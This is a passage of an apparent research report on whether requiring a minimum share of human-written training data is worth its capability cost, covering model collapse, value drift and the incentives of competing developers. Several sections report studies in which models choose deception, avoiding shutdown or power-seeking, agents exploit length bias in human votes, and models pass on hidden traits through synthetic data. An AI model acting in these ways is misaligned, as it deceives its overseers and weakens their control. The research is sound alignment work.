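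Growth in training compute may slow, and the same multiplier would then mean a longer delay. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI expects this to stop around 2027 because runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Without longer runs, growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. The leading companies have also been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI notes that once that share is large, their growth will depend more on how fast total chip production grows. The last column is based on the computing power of new chips sold each quarter, which is rising 2.5-fold a year.

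The delay does not grow as long as the multiplier and g stay the same. A developer three months behind its unconstrained path this year would still be three months behind it next year. The table probably overstates the lag in capability, because better algorithms also contribute to progress. If better algorithms doubled the value of each unit of compute every year, the effective g would be 10 instead of 5, and a multiplier of 1.43 would mean a delay of 1.9 months.

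### Pretraining

The three open models with usable figures all used more than 30 percent human data in pretraining, so a 30 percent floor at that stage would not have reduced their capabilities. Higher floors would constrain only some of them, and the result for K2-Horizon depends on whether rephrased text counts as human.

| Floor | K2-Horizon, strict count (h\* = 31%) | K2-Horizon, looser count (h\* = 55%) | Trinity Large, strict count (h\* = 60%) | Laguna XS.2, strict count (h\* = 87%) |
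|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.38 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 2.30 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1 |

To reach 50 percent under the strict count, the K2 team would keep the roughly 15 trillion synthetic tokens in its 22-trillion-token mix and use its human text about twice, to supply 15 trillion human tokens. Yang and colleagues found that, for a 3-billion-parameter model, using text twice worked almost as well as having twice as much distinct text. At current growth, the multiplier of 1.38 would mean a delay of at most 2.4 months. The actual delay is probably shorter for general English, but it could be close to 2.4 months for mathematics and code, where additional web pages are a poor substitute for worked solutions.

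The 30 percent floor could start to bind as training runs grow. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) considers a next generation of models with 100 times as much compute and 10 times as much data. Available human web text would supply only about 10 percent of the tokens. If developers used that text once, h\* would be 10 percent, and a 30 percent floor would have a ceiling of 0.9/0.7, or 1.29. To meet the floor, developers would have to use their human text three or four times.

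### Fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, the extra computing power is trivial. Developers of reasoning models use almost no human demonstrations, so h\* is close to zero and a 30 percent floor by tokens would multiply fine-tuning compute by at most 1.43. But supervised fine-tuning accounts for less than 2 percent of K2-Horizon's training, so the floor would add under 1 percent to the total. The writing would cost much more than the computing power. Adding human demonstrations instead of substituting them raises the number of human-written tokens required from 99 billion to 141 billion, or about $10.6 billion at the wage and writing speed assumed earlier.

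These calculations are of little use if the human demonstrations make the model worse, which they may. The human solutions that Du and colleagues collected did not help their base model, but that model had not yet learned to reason at length, so it had little reasoning ability to damage. A model that already reasons well can get worse. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct on human solutions to hard problems, and its score on the 2025 AIME fell from 48.1 to 33.9 percent.

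Both experiments used only human solutions. Under a 30 percent rule, the other 70 percent of the data could still be long model-written solutions, and the capability loss might be much smaller. There is still some reason to expect harm. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on low-quality solutions broadly hurt performance, while verified long solutions improved it across several subjects. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model the form of good reasoning. In one study, fine-tuning on as few as 10 examples substantially improved performance even though their content was corrupted. If form matters that much, a large minority of short, polished human solutions could teach the model to stop exploring too early.

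The survey also covers a dispute over whether fine-tuning before reinforcement learning helps. One group found that it helps weak base models and can harm strong ones. Another found that bugs in the training software explained some of the reported advantages of alternative methods, and that ordinary fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning worked best after it fixed the bugs. Later reinforcement learning could therefore repair the harm from a human share in fine-tuning, or the harm could limit what reinforcement learning achieves.

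### Human demonstrations in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the effect of a human share on capability depends on what people contribute. Having them write some tasks or score some attempts should mostly require money and time. The effect of requiring human demonstrations is uncertain, with experimental results ranging from a large loss in capability to a modest gain.

Qu and colleagues tested several ways of using the same human solutions. They chose 256 problems that their starting model had failed in all of 128 attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning had very few successes to learn from. They tried training the model to imitate the full solutions, or a human opening followed by a correct ending that the model had written. In their own method, the opening appears only in the prompt, as a hint, and the model learns from its own attempts to continue. They used the shortest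 opening that let the starting model succeed at least once, and trained on an equal mix of the problems with and without hints.

| Training | Hard training problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025, a harder contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 13.6% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Imitating full human solutions | 2.0% | 33.9% | 24.5% |
| Imitating human openings with model-written endings | 5.1% | 38.1% | 30.1% |
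| Reinforcement learning with human openings as hints | 15.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |

Training the model to imitate human solutions hurt it, while giving it the same human material as hints helped. The paper's explanation is that a model trained closely on the solutions memorizes them and stops exploring, while a model trained on them briefly can no longer write reliably in either its own style or the human one. With hints, the model restates the human idea in its own words and later reaches it without help. When instructed not to restate any of the hint, the model solved more problems with hints but fewer without them.

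The paper is unclear about whether the imitation scores were measured before or after further reinforcement learning. It reports that models trained with imitation and then reinforcement learning solved virtually no more of the hard problems than models trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the human solutions brought no lasting benefit as training targets. The benefit of hints also shrank on the easier contest, the AIME, when the training set included 1,000 easier problems. Hints then added 0.1 points on the AIME and 3.4 on HMMT.

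Qu and colleagues also tried putting human solutions into the groups of scored attempts, which is close to what a quota on demonstrations would require, but could not get the training to run stably. Human authorship is probably not the only cause, because model-written demonstrations can also make training unstable. *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025) used solutions from stronger models and found that a weak student was prone to collapse. Methods that relied heavily on imitation worked better when the expert wrote more like the student, and human solutions are especially unlike the student's writing. *MOER* (2026) describes collapses in which responses kept getting longer, and prevents them by removing failed continuations of expert solutions.

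Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, avoid imitation by using human examples to train a judge. The judge is a second model that learns to tell human work from the first model's output. The first model then earns:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × judge's probability that a person wrote it

The method gives no reward for a wrong answer, however human it looks, so human style can't outweigh correctness. In a bug-fixing test with 22,000 human corrections to Python programs, accuracy rose from 50 to 65 percent, about the same as with ordinary reinforcement learning, but the model made small edits like a person's instead of rewriting whole programs. Simple imitation also produced small edits, but with little gain in accuracy. In story writing, the share of stories that another model chose over human ones rose from 2 to 22 percent, slightly less than with ordinary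 reinforcement learning.

Damani and colleagues also tried a more common approach, which is to train the model to imitate people and then penalize it for moving away from that starting point. In story writing, this kept less of the human style than their own method did, and it limited the gains in quality. Their method takes extra computing power because it requires training a second model of the same size, but their results show that a model can learn from human demonstrations during reinforcement learning with almost no loss of accuracy.

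A rule that counted only the text a model learns to write would exclude both methods that worked, because the hints stay in the prompt and the human bug fixes train the judge. A developer could comply by replaying ordinary human text from pretraining between rounds of reinforcement learning. OpenAI did something similar for InstructGPT, an early assistant model, and greatly reduced the capability the model lost in training. Replay would add little to the cost of training and would probably be harmless, though old web pages may do little to teach a model how to act.

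None of these experiments tests a model that is already better than the people who wrote the demonstrations. People can't demonstrate solutions to problems no one has solved, and on other problems their examples might pull such a model back toward weaker methods, as human games seem to have done in Go.

### The cost across all stages

The multiplier for a whole training run is the average of its stages' multipliers, weighted by how much computing power each stage would use without the rule. The table uses an unforced share of 31 percent in pretraining and zero in every later stage. The first developer, like the K2 team, uses 83 percent of its computing power for pretraining. The second uses 40 percent for pretraining, 10 percent for mid-training and fine-tuning, and 50 percent for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, human demonstrations make up the required share of the updates.

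| Floor at every stage | Mostly pretraining | Half reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.02 (4 days) | 1.07 (15 days) |
| 30% | 1.07 (16 days) | 1.26 (52 days) |
| 50% | 1.49 (3.0 months) | 1.75 (4.2 months) |

The delay estimates assume that compute grows fivefold each year. For the first developer, the cost jumps as the human share rises from 30 to 50 percent, because the required minimum starts to constrain pretraining, which uses most of the computing power. The figures are probably too high for reinforcement learning, since imitating a finished demonstration takes less computing power than generating and scoring new attempts. They exclude wages, and they are upper limits only if the demonstrations don't harm the model's performance. If human demonstrations lowered the best score a model could reach, as imitation did in Qu and colleagues' work, extra computing power might not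 make up the loss, however much was added.

### Comparison with measured alignment taxes

Researchers have measured the capability cost of other safety methods, but seldom in a way that allows direct comparison. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) defines this cost as the capability lost when a developer brings a model to a fixed safety target. The loss can be expressed as a drop in test scores or as the amount of training compute that drop is worth, which is close to a compute multiplier. Without a fixed target, a weak safety method can appear to sacrifice little capability simply because it achieves less safety. A human-share rule sets the share of human data in training instead of a level of safety, so its cost in Canale's sense is unknown until someone measures how much safety the share provides.

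Canale found no earlier paper that directly measured how the effort needed to hold a fixed safety target changes with model size. He reanalyzed public data on text classifiers under attack and found that the computing power needed to keep the attacks' success rate below 10 percent grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much. In a second study, on Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the effort needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size. These defenses take up a shrinking share of the budget as models grow. A required human share instead takes up a constant fraction if h\* stays the same, and a growing one if h\* falls, up to the ceiling.

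A safety method can also improve capability. Canale cites earlier work in which training on human preferences reduced the capability of models below about 10 billion parameters but improved the test scores of models with 13 billion and 52 billion. Conversely, *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* found that fine-tuning on long model-written solutions improved reasoning but weakened safety, as models used their reasoning to justify answering harmful requests.

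In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four open models before and after removing their tendency to refuse. They asked harmless questions that sound dangerous, and defined the safety cost as how often another model judged the unrestricted version's answer more helpful. The cost was generally higher in the five other languages they tested than in English. Refusals explained only part of it, because the original models also gave less detailed and less practical answers when they did respond. Sun and colleagues reduced interference between safety training and other skills, which raised the average gain from safety training from 34.0 to 42.7 percent on one model. That average combines safety and capability scores, so it does not isolate the loss of capability.

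These results don't show whether reserving a human share would reduce capability more or less than other safety methods. Converting preference rates and combined scores into computing power requires knowing how much extra training would produce the same change.

### The missing experiment

To measure the tax directly, researchers would train otherwise identical models with human shares of, for example, 0, 10, 30 and 50 percent, changing the share in one training stage at a time. Training for several lengths at each share would show how much computing power each share needs to reach the same capability, which is the multiplier. If researchers also tested every model for safety, they could find Canale's capability cost by comparing the cheapest run that meets a fixed safety target under the floor with the cheapest that meets it without one.

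A small robotics study comes close to the basic design. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) trained robots on four tasks, using either 40 human demonstrations per task or 20 human and 20 generated ones. Each version succeeded in 41 of 80 trials. With so few trials, the true success rates could differ by about 15 percentage points in either direction. The study had no version trained on only the 20 human demonstrations, so it can't show whether the generated ones helped. An experiment on human shares would need the equivalent control, a model trained on the synthetic part alone.

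The experiment would also have to be very precise. The formula from Qin and colleagues predicts an error of about 2.71 for a 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens. Cutting the model's effective data to 76 percent, as in the earlier example, raises the predicted error by only about 3 percent, to about 2.79, although making up the difference would take 32 percent more data. The formula's predictions for single-pass runs are typically off by about 4 percent, which is more than this increase. Researchers would therefore need repeated, closely matched runs. They would also need to test mathematics, programming and factual recall, because one of these skills could decline while the average prediction error stayed flat.

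Measuring the effect of human demonstrations in reinforcement learning requires a separate set of training runs that use the same examples as imitation targets, as hints and as training data for a judge. Some of these runs should start with models that already outperform the people who wrote the examples.

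## What would the human share give in return?

A minimum human share could be worth the lost capability if it kept models capable over many generations or kept their values closer to people's. Models do become less capable when developers discard their human data and train each model on the previous one's output, but keeping the old data or checking the new data can often prevent this with less sacrifice. There is little evidence that a minimum share helps with values. In several experiments, the content of the training data or how people used it mattered more than whether people or models had written it. The best remaining argument for a minimum share is that it may protect against faults nobody has thought to test for.

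### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of quality or diversity that can follow when models train repeatedly on model output. Shumailov and colleagues coined the term and demonstrated the effect in several kinds of model, including a language model. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) describes two stages in those results. Errors first build up and move the model away from the original data, and then rare events disappear from its output for good.

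Rare events disappear because each model trains on only a sample of what the previous one could write. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a disease, and each model trains on 1,000 documents from its predecessor. The chance that none of those documents mentions the disease is 37 percent. A model whose training documents don't mention the disease can't pass on information about it to the next model.

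Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that errors can keep growing if developers replace the previous training data with each new model's output. If developers instead keep the original data and add each model's output to it, the expected error stays below a fixed limit, at least in the simple statistical model the researchers analyzed.

The toy model of drift used earlier shows why. Each model copies the average of its training data and adds a deviation of size e. When the data accumulates, the tenth dataset is a tenth of the total, so its deviation has a tenth of the effect. The table gives the total deviation from human data in multiples of e. Deviations add up if they are in the same direction but partly cancel if their directions are random.

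| Training data for each new model | Random directions, 10 generations | Random directions, 100 generations | Same direction, 10 generations | Same direction, 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 3.2 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| The same, with 5% new human data | 2.6 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 19.9 |
| The same, with 30% new human data | 1.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| All data so far, with no new human data | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 5.2 |

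For about 15 generations, keeping all earlier data works at least as well as reserving a 30 percent share for new human data, even though the human share of the accumulated data falls to 10 percent by the tenth generation. After that, the 30 percent share does better, but only against errors that always point the same way. Song and colleagues also cite a proof by Suresh and colleagues (2025) that any fixed positive share of real data keeps the drift bounded. That supports having a minimum share but gives no reason to set it at 30 percent.

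Current pretraining is closer to accumulation than to replacement, because developers such as Arcee and the K2 team keep their human text and add synthetic text to it. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are closer to replacement, although they too start from a model trained on a great deal of human text.

### How large a share prevents the loss

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, varied the human share over 20 generations. In each generation, they fine-tuned a fresh base model of 1 billion to 1.7 billion parameters on 4,000 posts from a growing pool, then added new posts from both the model and people. With Twitter posts, quality and diversity hardly changed when the model wrote one-sixteenth of the additions. The declines grew at one-eighth and one-quarter, and leveled off at about one-half.

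These results are discouraging for a modest floor. With a 30 percent human share, models write 70 percent of the data, which is in the range where the losses had already stopped growing. Avoiding most of the damage took a human share well above 75 percent. The first few percent of human data seem to have helped the least in this experiment, the opposite of what happens in the toy model.

However, the pattern varied with the kind of text. Losses relative to the starting point were small for two of the other collections, Reddit submissions and senators' tweets. For Wikipedia paragraphs, the largest losses came at intermediate mixtures. All the models were small, and another model judged the quality of the posts, so the exact thresholds may not apply to large-scale training.

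Kovač and colleagues also ran 1,600 chains on 800 clusters of posts to test which human data protects best. Chains run on higher-quality clusters deteriorated less, while those run on clusters with a more varied vocabulary deteriorated more. Human data from one website had little influence on what the models wrote in the style of another. A floor measured over the whole training set could therefore leave some subjects unprotected if developers met it with whatever human text was easiest to get.

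### Code models trained on their own code

Song and colleagues fine-tuned four code models, with 1.1 billion to 7 billion parameters, for five rounds. In each round, they trained each model on 5,000 programs it had written. Some runs had no filter. Others kept only programs that compiled, programs that were not too short or repetitive, or programs that the model itself rated highly.

Every model ended below its starting score, whichever filter the researchers used. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 37.2 percent to 4.3 percent with no filter, 9.8 percent with the compile check and 12.2 percent with its own ratings as the filter.

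In another test, they added a small "anchor" of fresh, verified examples, equal to 5 percent of the training data.

| Training programs | Share of starting score left after five rounds | Accepted programs that ran |
|---|---|---|
| All generated programs | 36.4% | 34.6% |
| Generated programs that passed an execution check | 24.7% | 89.4% |
| The same, with a 5% verified anchor | 18.0% | 89.8% |

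The check greatly increased the proportion of programs that ran, but neither the check nor the anchor slowed the decline. This is evidence against relying on a very small share of good data, but only weak evidence about human data in particular, because the anchor was defined by verification, regardless of who wrote the code.

The differences between the rows may also be partly due to chance. When Song and colleagues randomly reversed some of a filter's decisions, the remaining share of the HumanEval score was 23.0 percent with no reversals, 4.1 percent with 5 percent of decisions reversed and 25.7 percent with 20 percent reversed. A gap of 7 points is hard to interpret when results vary this irregularly.

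The fine-tuning itself may have caused much of the damage. With the compile check, Qwen2.5-Coder's score fell from 37.2 to 12.2 percent in the first round, before errors could build up over generations. Running the same fine-tuning on human code would show how much of the drop came from the procedure. The checks were also weak, because a program can compile and run without solving the problem.

Song and colleagues prove one general result about models that filter their own output. After filtering, the frequency of a program c in the training data is:

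new frequency = old frequency × acceptance rate of c / average acceptance rate

If the model is equally likely to accept everything it tends to write, the two acceptance rates cancel, and the filter does nothing. Their clearest example came close to this, as the model's ratings of its own code rose while its test scores fell. A filter has to rely on something outside the model, but that can be a compiler, unit tests or a fixed rule as well as human reviewers.

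### The training method can matter more than the data

A model can deteriorate even when it trains only on successful attempts. In *Success Can Still Fail*, Ng and Dodgson (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model clean up files on a computer. An attempt succeeded if it removed at least 5 percent of the disposable files, kept the protected ones and left the system usable. In each round, the researchers started again from the same model and trained it on up to three recent collections of successes, each with a target of 1,000 examples, plus 500 fixed "rehearsal" examples, which made up about one-seventh of a full training set.

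They compared four versions of the training objective, which minimizes the average over all tokens of:

loss = −w × log p + λ × distance from the starting model

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the correct token. The weight w is either 1 for every token or equal to p, which puts less weight on tokens with low probability. The penalty strength λ is either 0 or 0.1. The table shows the success rates after six rounds.

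| | No penalty | Penalty for moving away from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Weights equal to p | 22.2% | 61.5% |

Every version used the same fixed examples, so their share of the data cannot explain the differences. The version with both changes reached 92.3 percent after ten rounds. Data from a failing run was often still useful. When Ng and Dodgson used the best objective to train on the examples behind the 22.2 percent result, success rose to 66.8 percent. They tested only one model and one task, but the result shows that a decline over generations does not prove that the training data has deteriorated.

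The penalty keeps the model close to a starting point that had already learned from a great deal of human text. In Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, a simple equation describes this kind of anchoring. Suppose a model compares two equally good answers and keeps rewarding the one it found first. The logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities changes each round:

next log ratio = ρ × present log ratio + advantage

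With no anchor, ρ is 1 and the advantage grows without limit. If it grows by 0.4 each round, the first answer is about 3,000 times as likely as the other after 20 rounds. With the same gain per round and ρ at 0.8, the first answer is never more than 7.4 times as likely. The toy model of drift has the same form, and an anchor with ρ at 0.8 has the same effect as a 20 percent human share. Avestimehr and colleagues list the pretrained model, replayed original data and deliberate exploration as possible anchors, so human data is only one of several options.

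### When a human share pays for itself

Any capability benefit from a binding floor has to come later, from preventing a loss that builds up over generations. By the higher of the two earlier estimates, a 30 percent floor requires 26 percent more computing power. If the floor completely prevented a loss worth 2 percent of computing power per generation, it would make up for that extra computing power after 12 generations, or after five if the loss were 5 percent. A developer who noticed such a loss could also restore human data without a rule.

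Waiting for signs of trouble is reasonable only if the damage can be repaired. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), a theoretical study of repeated training on mixed data, suggests that it often can be, because later models can still improve with broader and more diverse data even if earlier ones were trained on imperfect data. That favors keeping a good archive of human text over reserving a fixed share of every training run for it.

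Automatic checks can replace human data when they almost never accept a wrong answer. Avestimehr and colleagues show why a small error rate becomes a problem as a model runs out of easy discoveries. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, half of them wrong, and the check accepts every correct answer and 1 percent of the wrong ones. Five wrong answers get through. If 100 of the correct answers are new, about 5 percent of the new material is wrong, but if only 1 is new, five-sixths of it is wrong.

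The rules of Go are free of such mistakes, and formal proof checkers are nearly so. Human data is more likely to justify the lost capability in areas without a comparable check, such as essays or advice. But Avestimehr and colleagues find human help most valuable when a model has nearly stopped producing anything new and correct. At that point people can suggest directions, contribute new candidates or check difficult ones, none of which requires a fixed percentage of human text.

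Developers can also preserve variety by changing how they select synthetic data. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) analyzes repeated training on examples selected using several preferences, such as one for accuracy and another for creativity. Selecting for a single preference can gradually narrow what a model produces, but in this theoretical analysis, selecting for several prevents this. People would still have to decide which preferences to include.

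### Does more human data keep values closer to people's?

Few experiments address the proposal's central question. The closest to a direct test may be by Kovač and colleagues, who also tracked the political lean of the posts their models generated. Over repeated training, the models' initial lean grew stronger, grew weaker or reversed, depending on the lean of the human posts. A quota would therefore pull a model toward the people whose writing the developer used, and they may not be typical of people in general.

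Training can also exaggerate the size of a majority in human data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagreed. The groups were defined by party, education or religion. The researchers built 11 training sets, with one group's share of the answers ranging from 0 to 100 percent. On the questions covered in training, models generally became more one-sided than their data, whichever training method the researchers used. For example, if one group supplied 70 percent of the answers, the model could side with that group more than 70 percent of the time. Having the models reason before answering reduced the effect.

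Adding balanced human data later doesn't always undo a preference. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced answers brought the models back to neutral, but training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers changed them little. *Value Drifts* (2025) similarly found that PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, mostly preserved the stances a model had learned in fine-tuning. The effect of a human share on values therefore depends on when and how the developer uses it.

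### Human demonstrations that weakened a value

Human-written data can also weaken values that a developer wants to keep. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 synthetic coding examples and another on 5,000 examples from Dolly, a collection of everyday requests and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks.

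On 30 questions about the treatment of animals, the original model scored 60.2 percent, the copy trained on Dolly scored 35.7 percent, and the copy trained on code scored 65.2 percent. The difference between the original and the code-trained copy could be due to chance. When a rancher asked about controlling wild horses, the Dolly-trained copy described culling methods and their cost. The code-trained copy also listed culling first, but it discussed the ethical concerns and alternatives such as fertility control.

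The experiment does not show that human authorship caused the loss. Dolly and the coding data differ in subject as well as origin, and Seawell and colleagues attribute the loss to subject. They argue that general advice uses the same parts of the model as moral reasoning, so training on one disturbs the other, while coding is more separate. Dolly also contains errors and badly written answers. The Dolly-trained model scored 22 percent on the test's control questions, compared with 56 percent for the original model, so it may also have become worse in general.

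A second test, on broader moral questions, gave inconsistent results. The code-trained model led by 25.5 points when the researchers ran the English questions alone, but by only 2.8 points on the same questions in a multilingual run. Reinforcement learning lowered the compassion score to 15.4 percent when the tasks were general requests and to 30.3 percent when they were coding, so coding data does not always preserve a value.

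Even with these weaknesses, the experiment shows a problem with a fine-tuning quota. Dolly would count in full toward the human share, but the synthetic documents that taught the model compassion would not count at all, so a developer could meet the quota and still end up with a model that had lost its compassion.

### Human votes and safety

Using human judgments gives people a part in reinforcement learning with the least loss of capability, but higher ratings from people don't guarantee a safer model. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each spent up to six days turning the same base model into an assistant. Visitors then compared the assistants' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Each agent received 213 to 276 of these comparisons and had three more days to improve its model.

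After adjustment for length and formatting, eight of the ten models moved closer to a reference assistant from NVIDIA in the human ratings. Safety results were mixed. One safety test, StrongREJECT, scores how useful a model's answers would be to someone trying to do harm, so a lower score is better. The model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash worsened from 2.6 to 24.5. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved from 12.2 to 1.2, and two others also improved.

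The agents had extra time and computing power as well as the votes, so Huang and colleagues could not isolate the effect of human feedback. Their instructions to the agents also never mentioned safety. The votes provided useful information about incomplete answers and unnecessary refusals, but they also favored length. In the first round, the longer answer won 72 percent of the decisive votes, and one agent later concluded that length was "the only lever" it had. People choosing the answer they prefer are not necessarily judging its safety, so a quota of human judgments would need to specify what people should assess.

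### Targeted synthetic text as an alternative

A much smaller amount of synthetic text can have a large measured effect on alignment. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, mostly from the web. For two of the models, they added synthetic news articles, research papers, stories and textbook chapters about AI systems facing difficult choices, equal to about 1 percent of the training text. For another, they removed most of the ordinary text about AI.

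They then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between two actions as an AI assistant. One action was well behaved, and the other involved something like deception, avoiding shutdown or gaining power. Some situations resembled ones in the synthetic documents, and others came from source material the researchers had held back.

| Training text | Bad choices, situations like those in the documents | Bad choices, held-back situations |
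|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus 1% about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus 1% about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models trained mainly on web text, so their human shares were probably high and nearly the same, yet their rates of bad choices ranged from 9 to 51 percent. Removing human writing about AI made the models better behaved, the opposite of what we would expect if more human text simply meant better values. People have written many stories and warnings about dangerous machines, and a model told that it is an AI may imitate those machines.

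The benefit persisted after fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training data included documents about well-behaved AI made bad choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only during the last tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit, so a developer could try the method on an existing model.

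Tice and colleagues report that their method lowered benchmark scores by no more than 4 percentage points on average across seven benchmarks. That drop might not be trivial, but the method adds only about 1 percent to the training text. For the same 550-billion-token run, a 30 percent floor would require 165 billion human tokens, compared with 5.5 billion tokens of targeted documents. Paying people to write the targeted documents would cost about $410 million at the wage and speed assumed earlier, which explains the appeal of having models write them.

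A choice between two written options is a limited test of behavior, because a model can choose the action a good assistant would take and still act differently when it has tools and a goal. The results were also not entirely orderly, since after the further training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Still, this controlled comparison found a large effect on alignment, and nothing comparable seems to exist for a human share. A developer could also use both methods, because a 30 percent floor leaves plenty of room for 1 percent of synthetic documents.

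### What a floor might protect against

Supporters of a floor can answer that targeted documents carry the faults of the models that write them. Developers can't always find those faults by reading the text. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites experiments by Cloud and colleagues in which models picked up traits from statistical patterns in unrelated data. It warns that models could pass on their values through synthetic data without developers realizing. Liu and colleagues used models with known political and religious preferences as teachers, and student models acquired those preferences even from training data with no opinion questions in it.

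A human share would only partly close this route. With a 30 percent floor, a teacher model could still write the other 70 percent, and Tice and colleagues found that 1 percent of the text can be enough to change behavior. Their documents about badly behaved AI had a much smaller effect than those about well-behaved AI, so good and bad influences may not spread equally easily. Using several unrelated models as writers, or having people check the text, would also reduce some of this risk, although the text can contain patterns that no reader would notice.

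The other part of the reply is that a broad collection of human writing includes many attitudes and customs that no developer would think to specify, and a floor would keep some of them in the training data. A developer who writes targeted documents has to decide which values to teach and how to test for them. Seawell and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness can erode any value missing from the training data, and standard safety tests would not have revealed the loss they found.

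The human share works like insurance, and its value is hard to estimate because it depends on failures that current tests miss. Researchers could still measure part of it. One team could train models with different human shares, using targeted synthetic data for a published list of values. A second team could then test the models on values it had kept secret. If models with a larger human share did better on the secret values, that would be direct evidence for a floor, and if they did no better, the case for one would be considerably weaker.

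An archive of human text offers some of the same protection at much lower cost, because a developer can return to it after finding a fault. But by then several generations of models may share the fault. A reserved share would provide whatever protection human text gives before anyone found the fault.

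## Would competing developers accept the cost?

Competing developers would probably accept a human-data share that delays them by days, but would resist one that delays them by months unless a government required it of everyone. A developer that complies alone bears the whole delay but shares the safety benefit with its rivals. A 30 percent floor would cause an estimated delay of roughly two weeks to two months, and whether developers would accept that depends on how much protection they expect and how far they trust one another. In 2026 the leading companies called for common limits, but each gave up little on its own.

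### A game between two developers

Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to meet a binding floor. Meeting it costs a developer t in computing power and wages. If only one complies, it also falls behind and loses a, which its rival gains. If both comply, both slow down and neither gains an advantage. Let P be the harm that each expects to avoid if both comply. If only one complies, suppose each avoids a quarter of that harm, because the other developer's model can still go wrong or pass on its faults through distillation. The table shows the payoffs relative to neither complying.

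| | B complies | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | A: P − t; B: P − t | A: P/4 − t − a; B: P/4 + a |
| A defects | A: P/4 + a; B: P/4 − t − a | A: 0; B: 0 |

Mutual compliance is stable if neither developer would gain by switching. That requires P − t to be at least P/4 + a, or:

P ≥ 4 × (t + a) / 3

With t at 1 and a at 4, the game changes character as the expected protection rises.

| P | Both comply | Comply alone | Defect alone | Best choice for each developer |
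|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −4.5 | 4.5 | Defect, whatever the other does |
| 8 | 7 | −3 | 6 | Do the same as the other |
| 24 | 23 | 1 | 10 | Comply, whatever the other does |

When P is 2, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma: both would be better off if both complied, but each gains by defecting. When P is 8, both complying and both defecting are stable, so the result depends on what each developer expects the other to do. The situation changes at P = 6.7 and again at P = 20.

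Both boundaries rise in proportion to the capability cost. If t and a are proportional to the delay, cutting it from 52 days to 16 lowers the first boundary from 6.7 to about 2.1. A floor at or below the share of human data developers would use anyway has no capability cost, so even a very small expected benefit is enough.

P measures only the danger that the rule removes. A developer could think AI extremely dangerous and still put P near zero because it doubts that human data would help. Many developers probably would, since little evidence connects a human share with better values, and this suggests that they face a prisoner's dilemma.

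The result also depends on how much protection one developer provides by complying alone. If it provides three-quarters of the protection instead of one-quarter, and P is 8, a developer that complies alone gets 1 and a developer that defects alone gets 10. Each developer then wants the other to be the one that complies, but would comply itself if it were sure that the other wouldn't.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield identify five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety: trust that others will cooperate, a large benefit from mutual cooperation, a small loss from cooperating alone, a small gain from exploiting a cooperator, and a bad outcome if nobody cooperates. Trust matters most in the middle case. When P is 8, developer A should comply only if it thinks B is at least 75 percent likely to comply, but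 when P is 12, a one-in-three chance is enough.

Repetition can also encourage cooperation, because developers train a new generation of models every few months. Suppose a single defection ends cooperation for good. When P is 2, cooperating brings 1 in every generation, while defecting brings 4.5 once and nothing afterward. Cooperation is then the better choice if the developer values each generation at 78 percent or more of the one before. But this works only if there is always another round, so it gives no reason to cooperate to a developer that expects one company to win the race outright.

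### When everyone shares the danger

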